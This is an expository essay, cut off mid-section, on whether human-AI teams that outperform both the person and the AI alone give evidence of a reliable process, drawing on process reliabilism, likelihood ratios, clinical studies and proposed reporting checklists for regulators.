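# When Human-AI Team Gains Are Strong Evidence of a Reliable Process

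## Human-AI teams that beat both members, and what makes a process reliable

A human-AI team is a person who produces an answer with the help of an AI system, such as a radiologist who reads a scan, looks at a program's reading of it, and then signs a diagnosis. When the team makes fewer errors than either the person or the AI alone, researchers call the result complementarity (some call it synergy). Designers have mostly treated complementarity as a goal. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argued that a history of such results is also evidence that the interaction is a reliable process, which gives a patient, a manager or a regulator some reason to accept the team's answers. They called the evidence strong when the gain is non-trivial, stable over time, robust to foreseeable changes in the cases and the software,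 and efficient, meaning that it doesn't disproportionately burden the people involved.

Judging that claim takes an exact definition of the gain and an account of what reliability is.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 old scans from patients whose biopsies later showed whether they had a tumor. For each scan, a clinician writes down an unaided answer, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final one. The clinician's unaided answers are wrong on 150 scans, the AI's on 120, and the final answers on 90.

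The hospital scores everyone against the biopsy results, which are the ground truth, or correct answers. Scoring also requires a prediction task, which consists of a kind of input (scans), a set of possible answers (tumor or no tumor) and a loss, a rule that assigns a number to how far an answer is from the ground truth. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Its average over the 1,000 scans is the error rate, which is 0.15 for the clinician, 0.12 for the AI and 0.09 for the team. Other tasks need different losses. For a blood pressure forecast, the loss might be the square of the forecast's distance from the true value. A hospital that considers missed tumors worse than false alarms could give them a higher loss, which might well change whether the clinician or the AI scores better.

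The protocol is the set of rules for how the person consults the AI and how the two reach a final answer. Here, the person answers, looks at the AI's reading, and then answers again. A hospital that showed the AI's reading first would be using a different protocol, so it could not assume the figure of 90 errors would hold.

The better member is whichever of the two makes fewer errors alone, in this case the AI. Complementarity requires the team's average loss to be below the smaller of the two separate losses:

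L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}

The team gain is the size of the difference:

team gain = min{L(human), L(AI)} − L(team) = min{0.15, 0.12} − 0.09 = 0.03

The team makes 30 fewer errors per 1,000 scans than the AI, a reduction of a quarter. The gain is positive exactly when there is complementarity. Complementarity is a yes-or-no criterion, so a team that made 119 errors would satisfy it just as the team that made 90 does.

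If the team erred on 130 scans instead of 90, the clinician would still do better with the AI than without it (130 errors against 150). This improvement over the unaided person is called augmentation. But the team gain would be 0.12 − 0.13 = −0.01, meaning the hospital would have made fewer errors on these scans by using the AI's answers unchanged.

Augmentation, in which a person with the AI outperforms the person alone, is the easier test. It is sometimes the relevant one, because law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, as Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone note in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). Where the AI could do the job alone, they add, most people tacitly expect the combination to beat both, since otherwise one would use the better of the two. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), by Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues, had already made the same point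 about research on explainable AI. Many studies had credited explanations with improving team performance, but in settings where the AI was already much more accurate than both the person and the team. In the paper's own experiments, with 1,626 participants on three tasks, teams outperformed both the person and the AI in every teaming condition, but explanations brought no significant improvement over displaying the AI's confidence.

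Both outcomes occur in real data, sometimes within one experimental design. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks, including classifying bird images and spotting fake hotel reviews. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) reanalyzed clinical studies in which doctors followed the "answer, look, answer again" protocol. In one, 21 endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions from 504 video clips with the help of a real AI tool. In another, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with simulated AI advice. The results, converted to error rates, are below.

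| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Team gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird images | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.09 | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Fake hotel reviews | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.31 | −0.04 | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.03 | Campagner and colleagues |
| Knee MRI | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.23 | −0.03 | Campagner and colleagues |

All four teams show augmentation, but only the bird and endoscopy teams show complementarity. Campagner and colleagues' counts for the knee study indicate that the radiologists missed many chances to benefit from the AI. On 284 occasions the AI was right and the radiologist's first answer was wrong, and the radiologist ended up with the right answer on only 46 of them. This mixed result is typical of the field, at least on average. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 420 more recent papers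 and found that teams outperformed people alone but did worse than the better member.

The criterion requires the team to beat the member that is better overall, across all the cases. A much tougher standard compares the team with someone who somehow knew, scan by scan, which member to believe. If the clinician and the AI are both wrong on 40 of the 1,000 scans, that person would make only 40 errors. The team's 90 errors beat the AI's 120 but fall far short of this standard. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, sets out both standards and suggests that the tougher one may suit high-stakes settings. Ferrario also proves that a team that adopts one member's answer on each case can never beat the tougher standard, however well it chooses. The argument that complementarity is a sign of reliability relies on the ordinary standard.

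### Reliability as a tendency

The word "reliable" in that argument comes from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief. A belief can be true without being justified, as when someone correctly guesses a stranger's birthday. Philosophers have long asked what the guesser lacks, and a traditional answer is reasons that they could give if challenged.

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, looked instead at how a belief is formed. Goldman contrasted methods that nobody regards as justifying, such as wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning and hasty generalization, with perception, memory, introspection and good reasoning. The first group produces false beliefs much of the time, while the second mostly produces true ones. Goldman proposed that a belief is justified when the process that caused it is reliable, meaning it tends to produce true beliefs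 rather than false ones. On this view, now known as process reliabilism, justification comes in degrees. A hiker who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than one who glimpses something far off, because beliefs formed from distant glimpses are wrong more often.

Goldman declined to specify exactly how reliable a process must be, because he considered the everyday notion of justification itself vague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the proportion of true beliefs need not reach 1.0 but must exceed 0.5, presumably by quite a lot. The team in the example is right 91 percent of the time, but whether that is enough for diagnosing tumors is as much a medical question as a philosophical one.

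Goldman's "process" is a general type of procedure that can run many times on different inputs. A single run is either right or wrong, so only the type can have a property such as being right 80 percent of the time. If the hospital's team misreads scan 417, the process it used may still be reliable, in which case a patient who believed the diagnosis had a justified but false belief. If a clinician ignores the scan, tosses a coin and gets the diagnosis right, the answer is still unjustified, because coin tosses are wrong about half the time.

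However, any single run belongs to many types, which creates a difficulty for reliabilists that philosophers call the generality problem. The reading of scan 417 is an instance of "a clinician using an AI," of "this clinician using this version of this AI," and of "this clinician using this AI late on a Friday," and each type may have a different error rate. Goldman already saw the extreme case, a type so narrow that it has only one instance and is therefore either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. Ferrario and colleagues stipulate the type by holding the task, the protocol and the AI fixed and letting the cases vary, and potentially the people too, provided they are qualified. That seems reasonable for a hospital, which wants to know more about its procedure than about how one person performs on a particular day. Strictly speaking, though, a new version of the AI then makes a new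 process.

The word "tendency" could also mean either how often the process gets things right over its actual long run or how often it would get things right in realistic situations that may never arise. Goldman left this open, remarking that people ordinarily assume the frequency they have observed will roughly hold in both. That assumption is pretty safe for eyesight, but we need an argument for it when the process involves a clinician and software that the vendor updates every few months.

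Goldman also limited belief-forming processes, with some hesitation, to events inside the believer's nervous system, which excludes a clinician consulting a program. Durán and others developed computational reliabilism, which extends reliabilism to beliefs that people base on computer output. Ferrario and colleagues extend it further, to the person and the AI working together.

### Being reliable, having evidence of it, and being right

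Each of these can be true of the hospital's team without the others: its process is reliable, somebody has evidence that it is reliable, and a given diagnosis is correct.

A process can be reliable even when nobody has evidence that it is. The standard illustration is Laurence BonJour's character Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to believe or disbelieve that he has it. One day he suddenly believes that the President is in New York. BonJour took it as obvious that this belief is unjustified, which is awkward for Goldman because a reliable process produced it. Goldman himself held that people can have justified beliefs without knowing that they are justified, as when someone remembers a fact but has long forgotten the good evidence for it. Whoever is right about Norman, a regulator has no grounds to approve a diagnostic team as reliable if nobody has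 checked its reliability.

The 1,000-scan test therefore gives the hospital evidence that the team is reliable, but does not make it reliable. If the team is reliable, it already was the day before the test. Ferrario and colleagues call complementarity "evidential rather than constitutive" of reliability. The evidence can mislead, since an unreliable team may get an unusually easy batch of scans. It is also defeasible, meaning that further facts can outweigh or undermine it. For instance, the hospital might find out that the clinician had seen 200 of the scans before.

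The check has to be independent of the thing it checks. Jonathan Vogel's example is a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her gas gauge reads. Each time it reads "full," she concludes that the tank is full and counts the reading as accurate. After enough of these readings she infers that the gauge is reliable, though she has never looked in the tank. A hospital would make the same mistake if it took the team's own signed diagnoses as the ground truth. The team would score zero errors on 1,000 scans whatever diagnoses it had signed. Agreement with biopsies is some evidence of reliability because a biopsy can show that the team was wrong.

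### What makes evidence strong

To judge how evidence bears on a hypothesis, we compare the hypothesis with its rivals. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false, or if a specific rival is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, an observation supports one hypothesis over another when this ratio is above 1, and the ratio measures how strongly.

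One hypothesis is that the team's long-run error rate is 9 percent. A rival hypothesis is that it is 12 percent, no better than the AI's. If the scans are independent of one another, the chance of exactly 90 errors in 1,000 is about 0.044 under the first hypothesis and about 0.00044 under the second. Both chances are small because any exact count is improbable, but only their ratio matters. The ratio is about 100, so the test strongly favors 9 percent over 12. If the hospital had used only 100 scans and seen 9 errors, the observed error rate would have been the same, but the ratio would have been about 1.6, which is very weak evidence.

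Those hypotheses concern error rates. The claim by Ferrario and colleagues concerns whether the process is reliable, which is a broader question, and the relevant observation is that the team beat both members. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 percent of reliable teams and 20 percent of unreliable teams would show a gain in a test like this one. The likelihood ratio is then 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so a regulator who started at even odds should move to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent. If 50 percent of unreliable teams would show a gain instead, the ratio drops to 1.2 and the regulator moves only from 50 percent to about 55.

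So the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how easily an unreliable team could have produced the same result, and careless testing makes that easy. Grote, Genin and Sullivan (2024), in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, warn against using the same data both to pick a model and to estimate its accuracy, because the estimate tends to be too high. A hospital would be making much the same mistake if it tried 20 protocols on the same 1,000 scans and reported the best result.

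### From past cases to the next one

Suppose the hospital avoids all of these mistakes. When the team reads scan 1,001, from a new patient who has not yet had a biopsy, nobody can compute a team gain for that scan. Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and note that if the ground truth were available at the moment of decision, the AI's prediction would be redundant.

Grote and colleagues explain that the success rate of a fixed prediction rule on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on future cases from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of cases in the same proportions. With a large sample, the estimate is unlikely to be far off. But this guarantee is about a rate over many cases, so we can't use it to determine whether the diagnosis on scan 1,001 is among the 91 percent that are correct or the 9 percent that are wrong. The guarantee also doesn't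 apply if the new cases come from a different distribution, and a clinician whose habits change with experience is not a fixed rule. This leaves the question of how a comparison on past cases can support trust in the team's next answer before anyone knows whether that answer is correct.

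## Team gains as the goal of collaboration, or as one sign of reliability

Most researchers who measure team gains want to know how to build a good team, which they regard as one that outperforms both the human and the AI working alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán use the same measurement as evidence for someone who has to decide whether to accept the team's answer, such as a patient deciding whether to believe the team's reading of scan 1,001.

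### Complementarity as the goal

Developers usually train an AI to be as accurate as possible on its own. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) argued that this is the wrong aim when a person will make the final decision. They compared this to doubles tennis, where the top-ranked singles player is not necessarily the best partner. The team's decision is the one that affects a patient or loan applicant, so designers should try to improve the team's performance.

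They worked the idea out for a simple kind of team. The AI gives an answer and a confidence level, and the person either accepts the answer or ignores it and solves the case alone. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses β points, and solving the case costs the person λ points of effort. If the person solves a fraction *a* of cases correctly, it pays to accept the AI's answer whenever its confidence is at least

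a − λ/(1 + β)

For a person who is always right (a = 1), when the team loses 1 point for a mistake and half a point for the person's effort in solving a case, the confidence threshold is 0.75. The person discards any AI answer below that, so the AI's accuracy on those cases doesn't help the team. An AI that is less accurate on those cases but more accurate on the answers people accept could be the better teammate, even if it makes more errors overall. The paper's experiments only partly supported this prediction.

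This explains why the team matters, but not why it should have to beat both of its members. The reason is that a team usually costs more to run than an AI alone. According to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, a rational developer would deploy a team only if it added utility. In one study that the paper reviews, people who estimated house prices were off by $331,000 on average. With an AI's help, their average error fell to $232,000, but this was still larger than the AI's own average error of $200,000.

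Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the law sometimes requires a person to decide. In those cases, the staffing argument is weaker and augmentation may be enough.

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) stated the view most plainly in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, where they called outperforming both the person and the AI alone the "ultimate objective" of human-AI teams. They attributed such gains to differences that tend to make the two err on different cases. The person and the AI may have different information, as when a radiologist has talked to the patient and the program has only seen the scan, or they may process the same information differently. A designer who wants a gain should look for such differences and exploit them, which means training an AI to do well on the cases that experts get wrong rather than to imitate experts.

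Hemmer and colleagues tested this advice in an experiment in which people classified images with the help of one of two AIs. The team gain was about 0.02 with the baseline AI and about 0.12 with an AI whose strengths differed more from the participants' own. Participants sometimes made errors by following the second AI, but its help outweighed those errors. So designers can apparently produce gains on purpose, at least in a laboratory.

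Complementarity remains a common goal. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) calls it "a dominant paradigm" in the field but argues that it conflicts with earning people's trust. People come to trust an AI that agrees with them but benefit from one that is right where they are wrong, and no single model can be best at both across all cases. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that current models, tested on real-world forecasting questions, do not naturally have the pattern of errors that a gain requires. It concludes that researchers should look for strategies that "explicitly optimize for and prioritize complementarity."

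### Four complaints

Ferrario and colleagues have four objections to treating complementarity as a "stand-alone gold standard," though they do not deny that team gains are worth having.

Ferrario and colleagues think that complementarity has too little theory behind it. They say existing explanations borrow general models of information processing that are not specific to AI or to any particular way of working with it. This is a fair description of Hemmer and colleagues' account, which uses a simple model of input, processing and output that would apply equally well to two people working together. That account explains why gains occur, but not why a gain should give an outsider a reason to believe the team, which Ferrario and colleagues try to explain.

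They also object that nobody can compute a gain without the correct answers, which is the problem with scan 1,001. The same is true of any measure of accuracy. But they point out that complementarity is harder to measure than an AI's accuracy, because the hospital has to record the person's, the AI's and the team's answers for every case, as well as how the team reached its answer. A clinic whose doctors always see the AI's reading first has no record of what they would have concluded without it.

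Their next complaint is that complementarity concerns only relative accuracy. If a clinician errs on 45 percent of scans, an AI on 40 percent and the team on 38 percent, the team has achieved complementarity, but no hospital should use it. An overall gain can also hide harm to some patients. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 scans in the hospital's test came from patients under 40, and the AI made 20 of its 120 errors on those scans while the team made 30 of its 90. The team made fewer errors overall, but the younger patients would have been better off with the AI alone.

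Finally, a yes-or-no criterion ignores the size of a gain and the effort it took. A tiny improvement that takes an hour of extra work per case counts the same as a large one that takes a minute. This complaint about the criterion is fair, but it applies less to the researchers who use it. Hemmer and colleagues also measure the size of the gain. In their main illustration, the AI gets 13 of 25 cases wrong, the person gets 15 wrong and the team gets 9 wrong, so the team has removed 4 of the better member's 13 errors. Bansal and colleagues include an explicit penalty for human effort, λ. However, neither measure covers the wider burdens that Ferrario and colleagues have in mind, such as training and monitoring.

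Ferrario and colleagues also suggest that these weaknesses help explain why experiments so often fail to find a gain. This seems doubtful. A better theory might lead to better protocols, but the lack of a theory of justification is not why radiologists in the knee MRI study passed over correct advice.

### Computational reliabilism

Their alternative starts from computational reliabilism, which *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) presents as a response to the opacity of algorithms. No one can follow every step a large neural network takes to reach an output. Someone who wants a reason to believe the output could try to make the network's workings visible, for example with software that identifies the symptoms that led a program to predict flu. Durán instead asks whether the system is reliable. On this view, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable system generated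 it, and a reliable system is one whose outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time.

Goldman left the meaning of "tendency" open, but Durán treats reliability as a propensity, meaning what the system would usually do across an appropriate range of cases. A good track record is one kind of evidence for that propensity. Durán uses "reliability indicators" to mean the methods, measurements, skills and practices that give people grounds for considering a system reliable.

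Durán's model for this is the microscope. It is reliable partly because its makers applied the laws of optics when they designed and calibrated it, its users know what they are looking at, and other scientists have the expertise to dispute what a user claims to have seen.

Even a very high score does not make the other indicators unnecessary. Durán's example is a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, built in 2016 to sort ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal." They used more than 1,850 photos, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of the two groups and 0.5 means chance. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which they took as a sign that the original result was not an artifact of overfitting. Durán argues that nobody is justified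 in believing that someone is a criminal on the basis of this network's output, however accurate it is. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used only facial features.

It is not entirely clear what this example proves. Durán suspects that the score would not hold up on a larger and more varied set of photos. If so, the network was never reliable in Goldman's sense, and a better test would have shown that. But Durán intends the conclusion to stand even if the score did hold up, which implies that a reliable system needs more than a high proportion of correct outputs. For human-AI teams, if reliability is only the proportion of correct answers, the other indicators are useful mainly for judging whether a measured error rate will last. If reliability requires more than that, the indicators are themselves requirements for a team to count as reliable.

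Durán sorts the indicators into three families, which Ferrario and colleagues adapt to human-AI teams.

| Family | What it concerns | Examples for a diagnostic team |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | How well the process works | Team gains; how often the person corrects the AI; stable results; error rates for subgroups of patients |
| Fit with domain standards | Whether this is a sound way to answer the question in this field | A well-defined diagnosis; relevant inputs; validation under the intended conditions of use; well-calibrated confidence levels; an acceptable balance of missed tumors and false alarms |
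| Social practices | Whether institutions keep the process working | Training; clear roles; incident reports; someone accountable for outcomes; warning of software updates |

No single indicator can establish reliability in every setting, and how much each one counts depends on the task and what is at stake. An indicator can also become less useful as new methods and standards appear. Weaknesses can reinforce one another, as in Durán's example of Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly enough to catch critical bugs. The error messages were cryptic, the operators lacked the training to interpret them, and the machine had no backup mechanism to prevent a software fault from becoming a catastrophe.

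### From the algorithm to the team

Durán asks whether someone should believe an algorithm's output. Ferrario and colleagues change both the process being evaluated and the person who needs a reason to believe its output.

The process now consists of a person and an AI working under a fixed protocol. Ferrario and colleagues defend treating the pair as a single process by appealing to work in philosophy and cognitive science on distributed cognition, the idea that people and their tools can share a piece of thinking. It follows that the AI does not have to be reliable by itself. A protocol can limit the influence of a program known to be often wrong, for instance by sending disagreements to a second reader, and the process as a whole may still be reliable.

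A third party, such as a patient, a manager or a regulator, needs a reason to believe the result of a human-AI collaboration. After a clinician decides whether to believe an AI, the patient has to decide whether to believe the clinician, and usually can't observe how the clinician and the AI arrived at the diagnosis. According to Ferrario and colleagues, the patient is justified in believing that the diagnosis is adequate if and only if a reliable human-AI interaction produced it.

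Taken literally, this means the patient needs no evidence of reliability, just as Norman needed none on Goldman's view. Some critics of computational reliabilism doubt that justification transfers so easily. But a regulator does need evidence, and the record of team gains can provide some.

### What a gain is evidence of

Ferrario and colleagues place complementarity in the technical performance family and call it a central indicator. They argue that a history of gains supports the counterfactual claim that the process would have been less reliable if either member had acted alone. In the hospital's test, each member alone made more errors than the team.

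But the counterfactual claim goes beyond those error counts in two ways. It assumes the clinician's first answers show how the clinician would perform with no AI available, though someone who knows a second look is coming may take less care over the first. It also describes a tendency that extends to scans outside the test, and one good batch is not much evidence about those. This is why Ferrario and colleagues stress gains that accumulate over time. They think a run of such gains is a sign that the person and the AI divide the work usefully.

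They call complementarity "evidential rather than constitutive" of reliability partly because a team gain does not guarantee reliability. A team can outperform both the human and the AI alone even when the AI is poor, and an untrained user can beat an excellent AI on one set of cases but still be unsafe to rely on.

A team gain is not necessary for reliability either. Suppose an AI makes no errors on any test set. Its average loss is 0, and since a loss can't be negative, no team can do better, so complementarity is impossible. But a clinician who signs whatever the AI reports takes part in a process that has been right every time, and that process shouldn't be called unreliable just because the team did no better than the AI. The same applies to a clinician who never makes a mistake.

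Ferrario and colleagues call these cases degenerate and set them aside. But the difficulty starts well before perfection. If the AI errs on 2 scans in 1,000, even an excellent team can gain at most 0.002. The more accurate the better member is, the less we can conclude from the absence of a gain.

Relaxing the definition so that a team also qualifies if it equals its better member could avoid this problem. Ferrario and colleagues mention this option but keep the strict version. Under the relaxed definition, the clinician who signs the perfect AI's reports would pass, but so would any team in which the weaker member copies the stronger, so passing would no longer be a sign that working together had achieved anything.

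The tougher, scan-by-scan standard causes the opposite problem. Ferrario shows that in a yes-or-no diagnosis, a compromise between the two members can't meet it. If the clinician puts the probability of a tumor at 70 percent and the AI puts it at 90, a compromise of 80 is worse than the AI's figure if there is a tumor and worse than the clinician's if there isn't. To do better than both, the team would have to go above 90 when there is a tumor or below 70 when there isn't. A compromise can beat both members when they forecast blood pressure, because the true value can lie between their forecasts. A hospital that used this standard for diagnoses would rarely have a gain to report, so it would have to argue for its team's reliability on other grounds.

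Using the ordinary definition, Ferrario and colleagues hold that complementarity is strong evidence of reliability when the gains are:

- "non-trivial in magnitude," meaning practically meaningful for the domain
- "stable across time"
- "robust to foreseeable distribution shifts and system updates"
- "efficient," meaning "not achieved by shifting disproportionate cognitive or organizational burden onto human operators"

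They do not quantify any of these conditions, although they do offer a formula for subtracting cost from gain. Stability and robustness clearly matter, since a third party wants to know whether past performance will continue. The relevance of efficiency is less clear, because an exhausting protocol could produce correct answers just as often as an easy one. The effort required would then be a reason not to use the protocol, but not a reason to doubt its answers. The best connection is probably that overworked people start taking shortcuts, so a gain that requires a lot of effort is less likely to last.

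### Three cases

Ferrario and colleagues apply the account to the cases of a dermatologist, a student and a forensic examiner, but report no measurements for them. The cases therefore show what the account implies but don't test it.

The dermatologist uses an AI that classifies skin images as benign or malignant. She pays attention to how uncertain the system is, reviews cases where it disagrees with her, and asks colleagues when its answer conflicts with clinical knowledge. The manufacturer has published many studies of the system and documents how it works. The clinic runs regular training and compares the accuracy of the AI, the dermatologists and the human-AI teams. All three families of indicators support the reliability of the process, and Ferrario and colleagues consider it highly reliable. The team gain is further evidence of reliability only if it is non-trivial and doesn't overburden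 the dermatologist, and they expect the burden to shrink as she gains experience.

Jack is a mathematics student who does his exercises with a free language model. The model makes plausible-looking mistakes, skips assumptions and occasionally invents steps. Nobody has properly validated it for this work, and no institution endorses it. But Jack makes it produce alternative calculations, tests edge cases and checks its results against his textbooks and lecture notes. He often catches the model's errors, and its answers sometimes help him catch his own. His friend Lloyd, who forgot to do the homework, wants to copy Jack's answers. Ferrario and colleagues say that Lloyd has some reason to accept them, because Jack and the model have a stable record of complementarity. But they rate the process's overall reliability as low, because the other two families of indicators are weak.

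Jack's case is the most revealing of the three because complementarity is nearly all the evidence of reliability, and it is weak evidence. The case is also less clear than it looks, because nobody has counted Jack's errors with and without the model. In the dermatology clinic, by contrast, someone compares the person, the AI and the team. Jack only has a habit of correcting mistakes, which makes a gain likely but does not establish one. The case also depends on the model being fairly weak. If it almost never made mistakes on his exercises, Jack's checking would seldom improve the answers, and his situation would be close to that of the clinician with the perfect AI.

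Clarice, a certified examiner in a busy forensic laboratory, uses a speaker recognition tool to compare short, noisy recordings of robbery calls with interviews of suspects. The tool reports how much more probable the recordings are if the same person speaks in both than if different people do. It reports this only under validated conditions, which exclude, for example, a heavily disguised voice. Clarice and the tool are both highly accurate and usually agree, so the team is only slightly better than its better member. Each further round of analysis takes her time, and she has to document it well enough to withstand cross-examination. Pursuing small gains can therefore delay investigations and lengthen court backlogs.

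The laboratory welcomes gains when they are easy to achieve but does not try to maximize them. Its reliability comes mainly from practices such as peer review, proficiency tests, version control and rules about when the tool should give no answer. According to Ferrario and colleagues, a process like this can be highly reliable even though its gains are small. Judges have good reason to accept the laboratory's results, and better reason than Lloyd has to accept Jack's.

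The two positions lead to different conclusions about Clarice's laboratory. If the goal is to beat both members by as much as possible, the laboratory is underperforming, and its managers should redesign the protocol or ask whether they need both Clarice and the tool. If a gain is only one sign of reliability, the laboratory has nothing to fix. Often, though, the positions apply to different questions. A designer deciding whether to combine a person with an AI needs to know whether the combination adds anything, while a judge deciding whether to accept a report needs to know whether the process is reliable. One can hold both positions, as Campagner and colleagues seem to. They cite the evidential reading as a useful addition to the theory and still describe synergy as the "primary objective" of human-AI interaction.

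### What to report and what to require

In practice, this means designers should stop optimizing for complementarity alone. Ferrario and colleagues advise them to prefer protocols that make disagreements visible and provide a way to resolve them, because explanations and confidence displays have not reliably improved teams. They also propose a 14-item checklist for designers to complete when they deploy a team, which the table groups by subject.

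| Subject | What to document |
|---|---|
| Scope and protocol | Intended uses and excluded cases; when the AI should abstain; how the person consults it and handles disagreements |
| People | Who may use the system; their training and competence checks |
| Performance | Errors of the human, the AI and the team, overall and for relevant subgroups |
| Gain and cost | Size and stability of the gain; its cost in stated units; whether the gain is worth the cost by the institution's own threshold |
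| Validity and uncertainty | Why the target, labels and inputs suit the decision; when uncertainty triggers human review |
| Fairness | The fairness criterion and its trade-offs; audits and remedies |
| Upkeep | Software versions; what triggers a new evaluation; incident reports; who is responsible |

Only three of the 14 items deal directly with the gain and its cost. A laboratory like Clarice's could therefore use the checklist to make a good case for its reliability without much of a gain to report. Surprisingly, the checklist covers error rates but not the number of cases behind them, which greatly affects the strength of the evidence. Ferrario and colleagues call the list minimal and expect some fields to add to it. The number of cases would be a sensible first addition in any field.

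They advise regulators to judge human-AI teams as practices that change over time. An approval based on one test can become outdated when the vendor updates the software, the mix of patients changes or staff use the AI differently. In high-stakes settings, they want regulators to require continued monitoring, incident reports, documentation of updates and new validation when circumstances change, and they see a similar approach in the European Union's AI Act. They also want the burden on people and institutions to be proportionate to the benefit. If a gain is small or fragile, regulators should restrict where the team may operate and supervise it more closely.

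They think regulators should not make complementarity a legal requirement. Institutions would then concentrate on passing a yes-or-no test of relative accuracy and might give less attention to the other things that make a process reliable. The rule could even encourage a hospital that was struggling to show a gain to buy a less accurate AI, which its clinicians would find easier to outperform.

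## The objection that only the team's own error rate matters

If a hospital can produce a team gain by buying a less accurate AI, one might doubt that gains are evidence of reliability at all. A process's reliability is how often it gets the right answer, regardless of how often anyone else would, whereas complementarity depends on how well the human and the AI each do alone.

The earlier team that erred on 38 percent of scans showed complementarity only because its members did even worse. At another hospital, the AI errs on 1 percent of scans and the team on 1.2 percent. That team doesn't show complementarity, but any patient would rather have a scan read there. If we know both teams' error rates, we seem to know everything relevant to which of them is reliable, and comparing each team with its members could only mislead us.

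Ferrario and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they made the same complaint about complementarity. But none of their four conditions for strong evidence limits the team's error rate. A team that errs on 40 percent of cases when each member alone errs on 60 percent could satisfy all four. Their counterfactual claim, that the process would have been less reliable with either member alone, is also comparative, so it could be true of a process too unreliable to use.

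No critic seems to have published a fuller version of the objection, so its details and the replies to it have to be worked out here from the definitions.

One recent study contains examples of both problems. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave members of the public and the language model GPT-5-mini questions that tested skills including factual knowledge, reading long documents and detecting deception. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, unaided people got 28.4 percent right and the model got 37.7 percent. People who saw the model's two likeliest answers, with a brief explanation of each, got 38.3 percent right. The team beat the model alone by less than one question in 122 and was still wrong more than 60 percent of the time. On a set of factual questions called SimpleQA Verified, the model alone got 98.3 percent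 right. The researchers left that set out of their experiments on combining human and AI answers because it had so little room for improvement.

### How a gain can count against a team

A likelihood ratio shows how far the objection could go. Suppose a regulator considers a team reliable if it errs on at most 5 percent of cases, and reviews 100 teams, of which 50 meet that standard. Ten of the 50 reliable teams show a gain, and so do 20 of the 50 unreliable ones. (These figures are invented.) The likelihood ratio is

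(10/50) / (20/50) = 0.5

A regulator who starts at even odds that a team's process is reliable should therefore move to odds of 1 to 2, a probability of one third, after learning that the team showed a gain, because the gain is evidence against reliability.

This can happen because reliable teams tend to have accurate members, and accurate members leave little room for a gain. Suppose a clinician working alone errs on 150 of 1,000 scans. With an AI, the clinician corrects 60 percent of the AI's mistakes but also overrules 0.8 percent of its right answers. The table shows the results with a weaker AI and a stronger one.

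| AI's errors alone | Errors the clinician corrects | Errors the clinician adds | Team's errors | Team gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 72 | 7 | 55 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 12 | −0.002 |

The clinician is equally vigilant in both cases. The team has a large gain with the weaker AI but misses the 5 percent standard, and it has no gain with the stronger AI but easily meets the standard.

More generally, suppose the AI errs on a fraction *e* of cases, and the clinician corrects a fraction *c* of its mistakes and spoils a fraction *s* of its right answers. The team makes fewer errors than the AI only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently if

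c/s > (1 − e)/e

This clinician's ratio, *c*/*s*, is 75. To improve on an AI that errs on 12 percent of cases, a person needs a ratio above about 7, but the threshold rises to 99 if the AI errs on only 1 percent. People would have to become much more discriminating as AIs improve for their teams to keep showing a gain. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* predicts that teams will fall further short of their potential as AI advances.

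### Whether the better member already meets the standard

The regulator in this example has ignored whether the better member meets the 5 percent standard without help. Suppose the 100 teams divide up as follows.

| Better member | Reliable teams | Of these, with a gain | Unreliable teams | Of these, with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the standard | 44 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Falls short | 6 | 6 | 45 | 20 |
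| All teams | 50 | 10 | 50 | 20 |

The 0 is not a coincidence. If the better member errs on at most 5 percent of cases, a team with a gain must do so too:

L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)} ≤ 0.05

All 6 of the reliable teams whose members both err on more than 5 percent of cases necessarily show a gain, because a reliable team errs on no more than 5 percent and so outperforms both members.

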